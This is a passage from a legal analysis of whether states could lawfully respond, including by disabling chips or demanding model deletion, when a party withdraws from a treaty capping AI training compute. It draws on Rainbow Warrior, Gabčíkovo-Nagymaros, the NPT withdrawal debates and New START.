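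New Zealand had called its request restitution, a form of reparation. According to the award in *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)*, it was a request for cessation, because the order would have made France do what the agreement had originally required. A tribunal can order cessation only if the wrongful act is continuing and the rule it violates is still in force. By 1990 France no longer had any duty to keep the officers on Hao, so their presence in Paris was no longer unlawful and the tribunal could not order cessation.

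France remained responsible for what it had done before July 1989. The tribunal cited Article 70(1)(b) and the British judge Lord McNair, who had written that a claim for breach, once it arises, no longer depends on the treaty. But New Zealand gained little from its claims. The tribunal believed it had the power to award money for the moral and legal damage, but New Zealand had not asked for any. It therefore declared France in breach and held that the published condemnation was appropriate satisfaction. It also recommended a friendship fund to which France would contribute 2 million dollars. France did not have to send back the two officers, who had both returned home more than a year early.

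The award concerns the orders a tribunal can make, but the same limit should apply to countermeasures, because Article 49 allows states to take them only to obtain cessation or reparation. The Commission's commentary on cessation adopts the tribunal's two conditions. After month 12, the remaining states therefore could not disable the chips to stop a run that had become lawful.

Injured states could still take countermeasures to obtain reparation after the wrongful act has ended. Paragraph 8 of the commentary to Article 49 allows this because a state could otherwise escape countermeasures by stopping, however serious its breach had been. Countermeasures are harder to justify when the reparation sought is satisfaction, such as an apology. According to the commentary, it is highly unlikely that a state could properly take them merely to obtain an apology from a wrongdoer that had stopped and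 offered compensation.

In Version B, the available demands therefore depend on when the remaining states act and whether the run is still going:

| When the remaining states act | Can they demand that the run stop? | Can they demand reparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exit takes effect, run still going | Yes | Yes |
| Before the exit takes effect, run finished | No, though they can demand an end to keeping the model if the treaty prohibits that | Yes |
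| After the exit takes effect, run still going | No | Yes, for the part before the exit |
| After the exit takes effect, run finished | No | Yes |

The remaining states could try to distinguish the case, but the text of Article 70 gives them little support, because it applies the same rule to a treaty that ends under its own terms and to a state that withdraws from one. They could argue that both governments had agreed in advance on the period that determined when the officers could leave Hao, whereas the withdrawing state chose its own exit date and could plan its breach around it. A tribunal might be reluctant to reward such planning.

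A better-drafted exit clause would be more reliable. It could follow New Zealand's argument and let a withdrawal take effect only after 12 months of compliance, excluding any time in breach. A state that started an illegal run in month 8 would then remain bound by the cap until it had stopped the run and made up the missing months.

### Deleting a model as reparation

Most forms of reparation would do little about a model that already exists. Compensation covers damage that a claimant can value in money, but the main effect of an illegal training run may be a risk that has not yet caused damage. An apology would not make the model less dangerous. A wrongdoer may have to promise not to repeat the breach, but such a promise makes little sense once the treaty no longer prohibits the conduct. The remaining states would therefore rely mainly on restitution.

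Article 35 of the ILC Articles defines restitution as re-establishing the situation that existed before the wrongful act. In Version B, that would mean deleting the model. National regulators have already required companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. No international tribunal appears to have ordered a state to delete a model.

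The withdrawing state would probably reply that the remaining states were making New Zealand's mistake and presenting a demand for cessation as one for restitution. It would argue that it should not have to give up the model if the treaty no longer prohibits it from training one. The remaining states might have an answer, because the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal remarked that the end of a treaty obligation may not by itself prevent restitution where a state can physically give back an object. The International Court of Justice had required such a return in 1962, when it held that Thailand must give back any objects it had removed from a Cambodian temple.

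A model file is more like an object than a military posting is, but the remaining states never owned the model, so deleting it would not give them anything back. A better argument is that deletion would not force the withdrawing state to obey the cap again. The state could train a new model the next day, and would lose only what it gained by breaking the treaty while still bound by it, which is what restitution is supposed to remove. This argument seems sound, though no tribunal has tested it.

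Article 35 also excuses a state from making restitution if doing so is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation.

A state can easily delete a model, but proving that no copies remain is difficult, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. That difficulty does not make restitution impossible. The state could not retrieve every copy of a model it had published online, or remove what its engineers had learned, but Article 35 requires restitution as far as it is possible, so the state would still have to delete its own copies.

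A remedy is harder to find if the run continued past the exit date. Suppose the withdrawing state trained a model for four months in breach and then for another two months lawfully. Deleting a copy saved at the end of month 12 would achieve nothing, because the finished model contains everything the earlier training produced. Deleting the finished model would also destroy two months of lawful work. A tribunal might still require this because the state chose to continue training a model it had trained illegally, but the remaining states could not be sure that it would.

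The second limit depends on a comparison of burdens. Four months on 100,000 chips is about 290 million chip-hours, worth nearly 600 million dollars at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour. That is a heavy loss, but the Commission's commentary sets a high threshold and favours the injured state unless the comparison clearly supports compensation.

The benefit is also limited, because the withdrawing state can train the same model again. Deletion sets the state back by about as long as the training run took, which could be four months, or about seven hours if the run only just passed the limit. The burden and the benefit therefore tend to increase together, which makes a gross disproportion unlikely in most cases. Deletion could be grossly disproportionate if hospitals or power companies in the withdrawing state had come to depend on the model, because the harm could then far exceed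 what was spent on training.

In month 14 of Version B, a remaining state could therefore argue that it may keep the chips disabled until the withdrawing state deletes the model. It would have to make that demand clear, because a demand to return to the cap would have no legal basis. It would also have to let the chips run again once the withdrawing state complied. At most, it could lawfully expect a delay, although governments might use the time to negotiate.

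### A duty to give up the chips before leaving

The MIRI draft would let the remaining states object much earlier. Under Article XV(3), a withdrawing state must spend its 12-month notice period helping the treaty's technical body certify that the state will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. This includes moving its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to an approved place outside its territory, or making them permanently inoperable. A state that leaves with working clusters has therefore breached the treaty, even if it has never exceeded the cap.

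This rule would change Version A. The withdrawing state kept to the cap for 12 months, but it still had 100,000 working chips on its last day as a party. It could argue that it was not late in removing them until that day, since the paragraph sets no earlier deadline. But the duty to cooperate applies from the start, so if the state refused to admit inspectors in month 2, it would already be in breach, and the remaining states would have ten months to take countermeasures aimed at ending the breach.

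After the exit, the remaining states would be in a weaker position than the drafters probably intended. The withdrawing state could rely on *Rainbow Warrior* to argue that its duty to surrender the chips ended with the treaty, so there was no longer a breach to stop. Restitution would not help much either, because Article 35 requires restoring the situation before the breach, when the withdrawing state still had its chips. The remaining states want the situation that would have existed if the state had obeyed, which is closer to performance of the treaty.

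They could answer that Article XV(3) would be pointless if it stopped applying when a state left, because its purpose is to control what the state can do afterwards. Article XV(4), which keeps a former party exposed to the draft's protective actions, supports this reading. A tribunal could well accept it, since Article 70(1) of the Vienna Convention releases a withdrawing state only "unless the treaty otherwise provides". But the draft does not expressly say that the duty survives, and a government planning to disable another state's chips would not want to rely on an inference.

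One more sentence in the treaty could remove the doubt by providing that the duty to surrender the chips continues until the state has performed it. The state could then lawfully train above the cap in month 14, but keeping the chips would still breach the treaty, and disabling them would respond directly to that breach. Alternatively, the treaty could delay the exit until the technical body has certified the surrender. The cap would then still apply, so the run in month 14 would also be a breach. This version is much harsher, because a slow or hostile technical body could keep a state in the treaty indefinitely.

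### Clauses that survive withdrawal

Negotiators in other fields have often used the freedom in Article 70(1) to include survival clauses, which keep some obligations or procedures in force after a state leaves a treaty. These clauses vary widely in how much they preserve.

Under Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that leaves must give six months' notice and remains responsible for anything it did before the notice expired. Russia stopped being a party in September 2022, after the Council of Europe had expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. The European Court of Human Rights went on hearing cases about earlier Russian conduct, and in July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine. Article 58 kept both the claims and the court available, but it could not make Russia comply, and Russia had already passed a law under which it would not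 carry out such judgments.

Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, also protects ongoing proceedings. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, but the state must still cooperate with investigations that began before then, and the Court can continue with any matter already under its consideration. The Philippines left in March 2019. Six years later its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte, whom the Court wanted over killings committed before the withdrawal. An AI treaty with a similar clause could require a former party to keep admitting inspectors who were already investigating a suspected training run. If it refused, it would be breaching a duty still in force, so the remaining states could demand that it end the breach as well as make reparation.

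Neither clause would make the run in Version A illegal, because both concern what happened before the exit. Many investment treaties go further, with a sunset clause that protects existing foreign investments for 10 or 20 years after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause lasts 20 years. Italy left that treaty on 1 January 2016 and later that month refused a British company, Rockhopper, permission to produce oil off its coast. In 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay about 190 million euros for the refusal. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, unrelated to the sunset clause.

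An AI treaty could apply the same idea to chips. The cap might continue to apply for five years to every chip a state acquired while it was a party, and the run in month 14 would then breach an obligation still in force. In Resolution 1887, the Security Council took a similar approach to nuclear exports. It urged exporters to insist that inspections continue on nuclear material and equipment they had supplied, even if the buyer ended its inspection agreement. It also encouraged them to reserve a right, if the buyer withdrew from that agreement, to demand the return of what they had supplied and any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with it. The equivalent for AI would be a right to demand the return of exported chips and the deletion of models trained on them. The Council only recommended the nuclear terms, so they bind a buyer only if it accepts them.

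A sunset clause may deter some governments from joining. For a state's existing chips, a five-year clause on top of 12 months' notice would work like a six-year notice period, while Finke argues that a notice period even a few months longer than four months could leave the parties unable to stay ahead of an outsider. Governments might more readily accept a narrower clause, such as one that ends early if a state outside the treaty begins training above the cap, which is when Finke most wants the parties to be able to leave quickly.

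## The view that the exit itself may be unlawful

The withdrawing state may not have legally left the treaty, though both views so far assume it did. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, an exit that breaks the treaty's own rules may have no legal effect. The state would then still be a party bound by the cap, so its training run would be a wrongful act, and the remaining states could answer with countermeasures.

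An exit may be defective because the state gave too little notice, did not explain its decision, relied on events unrelated to AI, or acted in bad faith. Version C, in which the state declares that it is leaving at once and starts the run a month later, is the obvious case. Version A could be another if the state waited its 12 months but had no "extraordinary events" to rely on. These defects differ in legal importance, and even more in how easily the remaining states could prove them.

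### Too little notice

The leading decision is the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of locks on the Danube, with works at Gabčíkovo, now in Slovakia, and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned most of its share of the project, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia had almost finished its part at Gabčíkovo and repeatedly asked Hungary to resume. Hungary refused, and in November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute dam on its own territory so that it could run the Gabčíkovo power station alone.

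On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia denied that the notice had any legal effect. In October it dammed the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water into the canal that fed its power station.

The 1977 treaty had no exit clause, so Hungary needed a ground in the general law of treaties. It offered five, and the Court rejected all of them:

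- A state of necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty, but it does not end the treaty, and the duty to perform revives once the emergency is over.
- Performance had not become impossible, because the treaty itself gave the parties ways to adjust the project to environmental needs.
- The political and economic changes since 1977 had not radically transformed what the parties still had to do.
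- Newer environmental rules could be worked into the project under the treaty's own articles.
- Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty in May 1992, since building the substitute dam was only preparation. The breach came when it diverted the river in October.

The Slovak Spectator (1997) reported that the judges ruled, by eleven votes to four, that the notice had not ended the treaty. They also remarked on the six days' notice and recalled that when no text sets a notice period, the parties should negotiate its length in good faith.

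Version C is simpler, because the exit clause requires 12 months' notice and the state gave none. The state might still try some of Hungary's arguments. Finke suggests that the parties to an AI treaty could probably plead a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than theirs. This seems doubtful, because the change must be one that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who write an exit clause for extraordinary events related to AI have surely foreseen a rival outside the treaty. A state that relies on this ground must also normally give the others three months to object, so it could not leave immediately.

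A plea of necessity would be more dangerous for the remaining states. It would not end the treaty, but if it succeeded, it would excuse the run for as long as the emergency lasted, and those states would have no wrongful act to answer with countermeasures. Hungary's plea failed because the peril was neither certain nor imminent, because Hungary had other ways of dealing with it, and because Hungary had helped to cause the situation. A government that could have asked the other parties to raise the cap would probably fail because it also had another way of dealing with the peril.

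In the Danube case, the Court found that the diversion was a response to Hungary's abandonment of the works in 1989, so the case does not show that a defective notice is itself a wrongful act. The Court rejected the diversion as a countermeasure because it was disproportionate. The defect in the notice mattered because it left Hungary's obligations in force. If the treaty had ended in May 1992, Hungary would have had no duty to resume the works when the diversion began in October, and on the reasoning in *Rainbow Warrior* Czechoslovakia could have demanded only reparation for past breaches.

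In Version C, therefore, the breach is the run, not the announcement. In the month between them, the state might break no law if it only prepares its data and tests its chips. A remaining state that disabled the chips in that month could be repeating Hungary's mistake of treating preparation as a breach. It would have a better case if the departing state had already expelled the treaty's inspectors.

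How long the state stays bound is less clear. Its notice could be void, in which case the cap binds it until it gives a proper one. Or the notice could take effect once the required 12 months have passed. The second reading seems more sensible when the only defect is the date, since the other parties still get the warning they bargained for. Under that reading, they could demand that the run stop until month 12, but only reparation after that.

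### Leaving without an explanation

Giving no reasons for withdrawal is not a defect under the clause in the example, which does not require them, but it could be under Miotti's draft, which requires a statement of the events behind the withdrawal.

The closest authority is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008). Djibouti had asked France for the investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti. Their 1986 convention allowed either country to refuse such a request if it considered that complying would probably harm its security or other essential interests. Another article required reasons for any refusal. In June 2005, France's ambassador refused the request in a single sentence that gave no reasons.

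Djibouti argued that a refusal without reasons was invalid. France replied that the duty to give reasons was separate from the right to refuse, and the Court agreed. It held that France had broken its duty to give reasons but could still rely on its right to refuse, because nothing in the convention made one depend on the other. Djibouti did not get the file, and its only remedy was the Court's finding that France had broken the convention.

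A withdrawing state would cite this decision to argue that it had left the treaty and owed the others at most a letter. Disabling 100,000 chips to obtain that letter would then be hard to justify. The remaining states could reasonably reply that the wording differs. The French duties were in separate articles, whereas Miotti's draft makes the statement part of the notice. A notice without the statement is arguably not the notice that the clause requires, so the six months would not start.

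Merely repeating the words of the exit clause would not be enough either. The Court said that even if France had cited the relevant article, it would have owed some brief further explanation, partly because an explanation lets a state show its good faith. The remaining states should ask for details at once. Djibouti never asked France why it had refused, and Judge Kenneth Keith would have denied Djibouti any further remedy partly for that reason.

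### Who decides whether the events are extraordinary

Suppose the state in Version C does explain that it is leaving because of sanctions over a border war. The clause requires events "related to the subject matter" of the treaty, and a border war has no clear connection with AI. But the clause lets a party leave if "it decides" that such events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Lawyers call this a self-judging clause because the state that invokes it appears to decide for itself whether its conditions are met.

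The case for a free right to leave starts from that wording, which the NPT shares. The NPT's exit clause also describes withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, the law professor Daniel Joyner (2012) describes it as a right to withdraw unilaterally. Ford reports that Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspections work when North Korea left, thought it "impossible" to deny the parties that right. The United States called it a "sovereign right" at the 2005 review conference. A practical argument is that a government will not usually let its rivals decide what threatens its survival.

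Two people who negotiated the NPT, the American George Bunn and the Russian Roland Timerbaev, disagree. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), they argue that the right is conditional because of how the clause was negotiated. Its wording goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. Britain and the United States first proposed a list of grounds for leaving, such as another party's violation or a test by a state outside the treaty, and a conference to assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought that any country could escape obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests. He also wanted to avoid any hint that the clause was about China. The two sides compromised on the phrase about extraordinary events.

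The drafters of the 1968 NPT added requirements that a withdrawing party notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and state the events it relies on. Bunn and Timerbaev infer that others may judge whether those reasons are adequate. During the negotiations, Egypt said that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power", and Brazil found little support when it tried to add further grounds for leaving.

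This history supports them only in part. The negotiators of 1963 dropped both the list of grounds and the conference, which suggests that they did not want other states to decide. When Brazil asked in 1968 why the Security Council should receive the notice, the American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss a situation that might affect international peace. That reason applies to any dangerous withdrawal, valid or not. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) see the text as a compromise that contains both a conditional and an unconditional right.

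The argument is weaker still for an AI treaty modelled on the MIRI draft, because that draft contains neither of the 1968 additions. Bunn and Timerbaev themselves treat the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a different case, because that treaty's withdrawal clause did not mention the Security Council. Miotti's draft is in between, since it requires a statement but does not require it to go to the Security Council.

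### How far a court would look

A self-judging clause does not completely rule out review by a court. In the Djibouti case, Djibouti accepted that France had wide discretion but argued that France still had to act reasonably and in good faith. The International Court of Justice examined whether France had decided in good faith and whether its reasons fell within the article it relied on. A French investigating judge had recorded that the file contained intelligence documents. The Court accepted this, and also accepted France's claim that the secret material ran through the whole file, so France could not simply remove some pages.

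This was a light review. In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, Keith (2008) agreed with the result but wanted a closer review. Keith, who had also sat as an arbitrator in *Rainbow Warrior*, argued that a state must use such a power for the purpose for which the treaty gave it, and must disregard improper purposes and irrelevant factors. He faulted the French judge on that test, because she had complained of an abuse of process by Djibouti and had not considered releasing part of the file. He questioned only whether France had used its power for the right purpose, not its assessment of its own security.

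For an AI treaty, the Court's approach would rule out a withdrawal based on a border war or an invented event, but probably not one based on a real development in AI whose danger the state exaggerated. Keith's approach goes further, because it looks to the purpose of the exit clause, which is to protect a party's supreme interests. A government that left to win a commercial lead for its companies would arguably be misusing the clause. But governments now describe AI as vital to both their economies and their armed forces, so a state could present almost any lead as a supreme interest. The requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject is also a weaker limit for AI than for nuclear tests, because AI is connected with so much else.

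An accusation of bad faith adds little if the withdrawing state has met every condition in the exit clause. In 1988, in Nicaragua's case against Honduras over armed activities across their border, the International Court of Justice said that good faith governs how states create and perform obligations but is not itself a source of obligation. The remaining states therefore cannot argue that good faith required the withdrawing state to stay. They have to argue that it failed to meet a condition in the exit clause because it never honestly decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

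It is possible to find evidence of that. If the state in Version C blamed its withdrawal on a rival's breakthrough the month before, but its contracts showed that it had been planning the run for a year, a tribunal might well conclude that the breakthrough was a pretext. The same kind of evidence would offer the best chance of challenging the withdrawal in Version A, where the notice was long enough. But a government that wanted to race may also have really feared losing. Unless officials recorded their motives with unusual frankness, the withdrawal in Version A would probably survive this challenge.

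### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and in 1993 they asked to see additional sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal. Its stated reasons were the inspectors' lack of impartiality and a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. One day before the three-month notice period ended, it suspended the notice, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to restrain its plutonium production.

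In January 2003 North Korea revived its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the NPT. It claimed it had served all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier, and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that this left the Security Council one day to respond to a notice that was meant to give it three months.

Bunn and Timerbaev also find the reasons inadequate, arguing that the exercises were routine, did not involve nuclear weapons, and could hardly justify leaving a decade later. They doubt, too, that biased inspectors would count as an event related to the subject matter of the treaty. That doubt goes too far, since the parties rely on inspections to check that the treaty is working, and a state could reasonably take unfair ones seriously. In 2003 North Korea complained that the United States was preparing to attack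 it. This looks more like a threat to supreme interests, but the complaint was not in the earlier notice that North Korea was reviving.

Nobody has settled whether North Korea left the NPT. The Security Council took no action on the withdrawal itself in 2003, largely because China and Russia preferred negotiations. In 2005 the G8 governments called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", as if it were still a party. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the exit as legitimate, while Scher and colleagues treat North Korea as a state that has withdrawn. The short notice may no longer be a defect, because far more than three months have passed since 2003, but the passage of time does not make North Korea's reasons for leaving adequate.

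The dispute over whether North Korea validly left the NPT has had less effect than one might expect. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions under its power to deal with threats to peace, which does not depend on a breach of any treaty. States that want to take countermeasures cannot avoid the question, because countermeasures require a breach, and the test did not breach the NPT if the exit was valid.

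The suspended notice is perhaps the most useful part of the story for an AI treaty. If a state may give notice, suspend it on the last day and revive it whenever it likes, it can serve nearly all of the waiting period once and later leave on a day's notice. In the example, it could serve 364 days, return to full membership for five years, and then leave the day before a training run. Negotiators could prevent this with one sentence stating that a notice lapses when a state suspends or revokes it, and that a new one must run for the full 12 months.

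### The American countermeasures over New START

Governments have rarely made this section's argument as openly as the United States did in 2023. New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) notes that the treaty has no provision for suspension. The United States responded with four countermeasures. The US Department of State (2023), in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty*, argues that the suspension was "legally invalid", so Russia remained bound by the treaty and its failure to perform was a violation that permitted countermeasures.

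| From | What the United States withheld | What Russia had done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces and facilities | Declined to provide its own |
| 1 June 2023 | Notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers | Stopped sending its own on 28 February |
| 1 June 2023 | Inspections on US territory, by revoking inspectors' visas and clearance for their aircraft | Refused US inspections since August 2022 |
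| 1 June 2023 | Telemetry, the flight data from missile launches | Refused to meet to agree on which launches to share |

The United States kept to the treaty's limits on weapons and told Russia about the measures in advance. The term "countermeasure" fits some of the four measures better than others. According to the State Department, the treaty did not require the United States to share telemetry without an agreement on the number of launches, so withholding it was closer to retorsion.

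Russia argued that the United States was "in material breach" because it had not converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use in a way that Russia could confirm. If that was true, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention entitled Russia to suspend the treaty. Russia also said that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling, and that arms control could not continue as usual while the United States was helping Ukraine fight Russia. The United States disputed each claim, saying that it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers, that Russian inspectors had visas and flight routes, and that the war did not excuse the suspension.

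The countermeasures did not bring Russia back into full compliance before New START expired in February 2026. An American official said that Moscow "refused to change" its course in talks shortly before the June measures became public, according to *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (Bugos, 2023). Russia did say that it would consider an American offer of wider arms control talks.

When Russia tried to stop performing its obligations under New START, the United States treated the attempt as void and acted on that basis. This is the best precedent for countermeasures in Version C, but it also shows how much the manner of leaving matters. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, and if Russia had withdrawn that way, the United States could not have called Russia's later silence a violation.

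The precedent is limited in two ways. First, the United States did not depend entirely on the suspension being invalid. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that the United States had already found Russia in violation before Putin's speech, for refusing inspections and failing to reschedule a meeting of the treaty's commission. The remaining states in an AI treaty would be wise to look for earlier breaches too, in case the argument that the exit was unlawful fails. Second, the United States responded by not doing things it would otherwise have done for Russia. Disabling chips inside another country is a much more active step, so a state could accept the American reasoning of 2023 without accepting that it justifies disabling chips.

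### When no court can rule

Unless the treaty already gives a court jurisdiction, there may be no ruling on whether the exit was lawful, either before or after the training run. Hungary and Slovakia agreed to take their dispute to the International Court of Justice, and France consented to Djibouti's case after Djibouti had filed it. A government that has just left a treaty to train a powerful AI system is unlikely to give such consent.

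The MIRI draft would send disputes to its Executive Council instead. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify, and the Council can then require it to give up hardware or recommend protective actions. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines hoping states would wait for a ruling before acting, but 36 hours is about five times as long as the run in the example needs to pass the cap. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so if either withdrew, both parties to the dispute would also be ruling on it.

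The departing state would have a weak argument if it claimed that the procedure no longer applies to it because it is no longer a party. In 1972, in a dispute between India and Pakistan over flights, the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape a treaty's jurisdiction clause merely by declaring the treaty suspended, since one purpose of such a clause may be to let a court decide whether the suspension is valid. The same reasoning should apply to a disputed withdrawal.

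Without a judge, each government has to apply the same legal test on its own, and a remaining state that takes countermeasures after misjudging the exit commits a wrongful act itself. The type of defect therefore matters, because some defects are easier to verify than others. The remaining states can easily tell that a state gave no notice, as in Version C, or that it gave no statement, though the legal effect of a missing statement is uncertain. It is harder to tell whether events were extraordinary, or whether a government honestly believed they were, because that depends on judgements and on documents that the remaining states may never obtain. A cautious legal adviser could support countermeasures against the run in Version C, but would probably advise against them in Version A if the only complaint was that the state's reasons were false.

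The remaining states can strengthen their position by objecting formally as soon as the notice arrives, as the parties to the landmine convention did when Ukraine announced its suspension. Their objections would not bind the departing state, but silence might later look like acceptance. Negotiators could go further by giving a standing tribunal, say, 60 days to decide whether a notice is valid. With a 12-month notice period, the departing state would know whether its notice was valid long before a proper exit took effect. In Version C the run would still start before the ruling, so the tribunal would also need the power to order a halt within hours.

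## The view that general international law still binds the state that left

A state that validly withdraws from a treaty is still bound by the rest of international law. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws must still fulfil any of the treaty's obligations that international law would impose on it even if the treaty did not exist. For example, a state that left the Genocide Convention still could not lawfully commit genocide, because customary law also prohibits it. If customary law also restricts dangerous AI training, the training run in month 14 of Version A could be the prior wrongful act that every countermeasure requires.

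Treaty rules and customary rules on the same subject exist separately. The International Court of Justice relied on this separation in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter, so it applied the customary rules on force and intervention instead, and found that the United States had broken them. The Court returned to the principle in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change that the UN General Assembly had requested. It concluded that a state outside the climate treaties still has customary duties to protect the climate.

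Customary law is unlikely to contain a limit as exact as 10^24 FLOP. The remaining states would need a more general rule, and the best candidate is the duty to prevent significant harm to other states.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The duty grew out of a dispute over fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which had damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

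Eight years later the International Court of Justice applied a similar idea outside environmental law. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors had died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the Court held it responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

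The standard is due diligence, which means a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent the harm. Whether it has breached this duty depends on the care it took, not on whether harm occurred. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice describes reasonable care as including effective laws and enforcement, attention to scientific evidence, risk assessment and, where necessary, notifying and consulting other states. A country with money and advanced technology must do more than one without. When companies carry out the activity, the state's breach is its own failure to regulate them.

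The duty covers only foreseeable risks. A court considers both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a catastrophe may call for as much care as a large chance of modest damage. A state cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate risks, because due diligence requires it to seek the relevant scientific information.

Foreseeability may be the easier part of the case in Version A. The withdrawing state joined a treaty whose main purpose was to prevent dangerous training, so it could hardly claim to have had no warning of the danger. It might answer that it accepted the cap as a precaution, without conceding that larger training runs are dangerous.

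### What the climate opinion added

The International Court of Justice held that the duty applies to global environmental concerns, even when no one can easily say which state's share caused the damage. Some governments had argued that it applies only to direct harm, such as fumes drifting over a border, and not to a global process to which every state contributes. The Court's position helps the remaining states, because the danger they fear from an AI system is also not tied to a particular border.

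The remaining states would find it harder to apply the Court's strict standard of care to AI. The Court called the standard for the climate "stringent" because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had established the risk beyond dispute. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, but they do not approve the findings of the nearest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report, which is written by independent experts. The remaining states would have to rely more on the Court's remarks about precaution, under which a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

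The passage closest to Version A concerns states outside the climate treaties. Under the opinion, a state that complies with the treaties in good faith probably also meets its customary duties. A state outside the treaties may meet those duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to customary law. This is relevant to the United States, whose withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026.

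Applied to AI, the same reasoning would require the withdrawing state to show that its training was safe enough, instead of requiring the other states to show that it was not. This would help the remaining states considerably, because they lose their inspectors when the exit takes effect. But the Court was describing treaties with nearly universal membership and decades of practice. An AI treaty among a dozen governments would be much weaker evidence of what customary law requires of states outside it.

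The opinion is also about the environment, whereas an AI system might do damage by disrupting computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, but only when activities cause it "through their physical consequences". An accident at a data centre would qualify, but it is less clear that the later actions of a system trained there would.

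Cyberattacks are a closer comparison. In 2022 two criminal groups based in Russia attacked Costa Rica with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Costa Rica's tax and customs systems stopped working, and doctors could not open patients' records. Chatham House suggests that even if the groups acted alone, a state with influence over them could be responsible for failing to prevent the attack. A government that let a company release a dangerous AI system might also be responsible for the harm. However, the British and Israeli governments have doubted that customary law contains a due diligence duty specific to cyberspace, so the remaining states could not treat a similar duty for AI as settled.

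### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, make the most developed argument for an existing duty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they combine two bodies of law to argue that states must already regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

The first is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues place AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, where precaution matters most. They point out that states have since extended the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law that covers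 dangerous technologies.

Druzin and colleagues also base their argument on the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that a state must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the Committee considered dangers from sea-level rise that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues infer from such decisions that a state must assess the dangers of advanced AI and set up rules for licensing, operating and supervising it, but they do not specify what the rules should contain.

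This argument helps the remaining states because a government that has left the AI treaty normally cannot also leave the Covenant, which has no exit clause. China signed the Covenant but has not ratified it, so against China those states would have to rely on the right to life in customary law.

Both parts of the argument can be challenged, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a rule of general international law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. On a weaker reading, the principle permits a state to regulate an uncertain risk but does not require it to. That reading would help a government defend its own AI rules against a trade complaint, but would not make another government's inaction unlawful.

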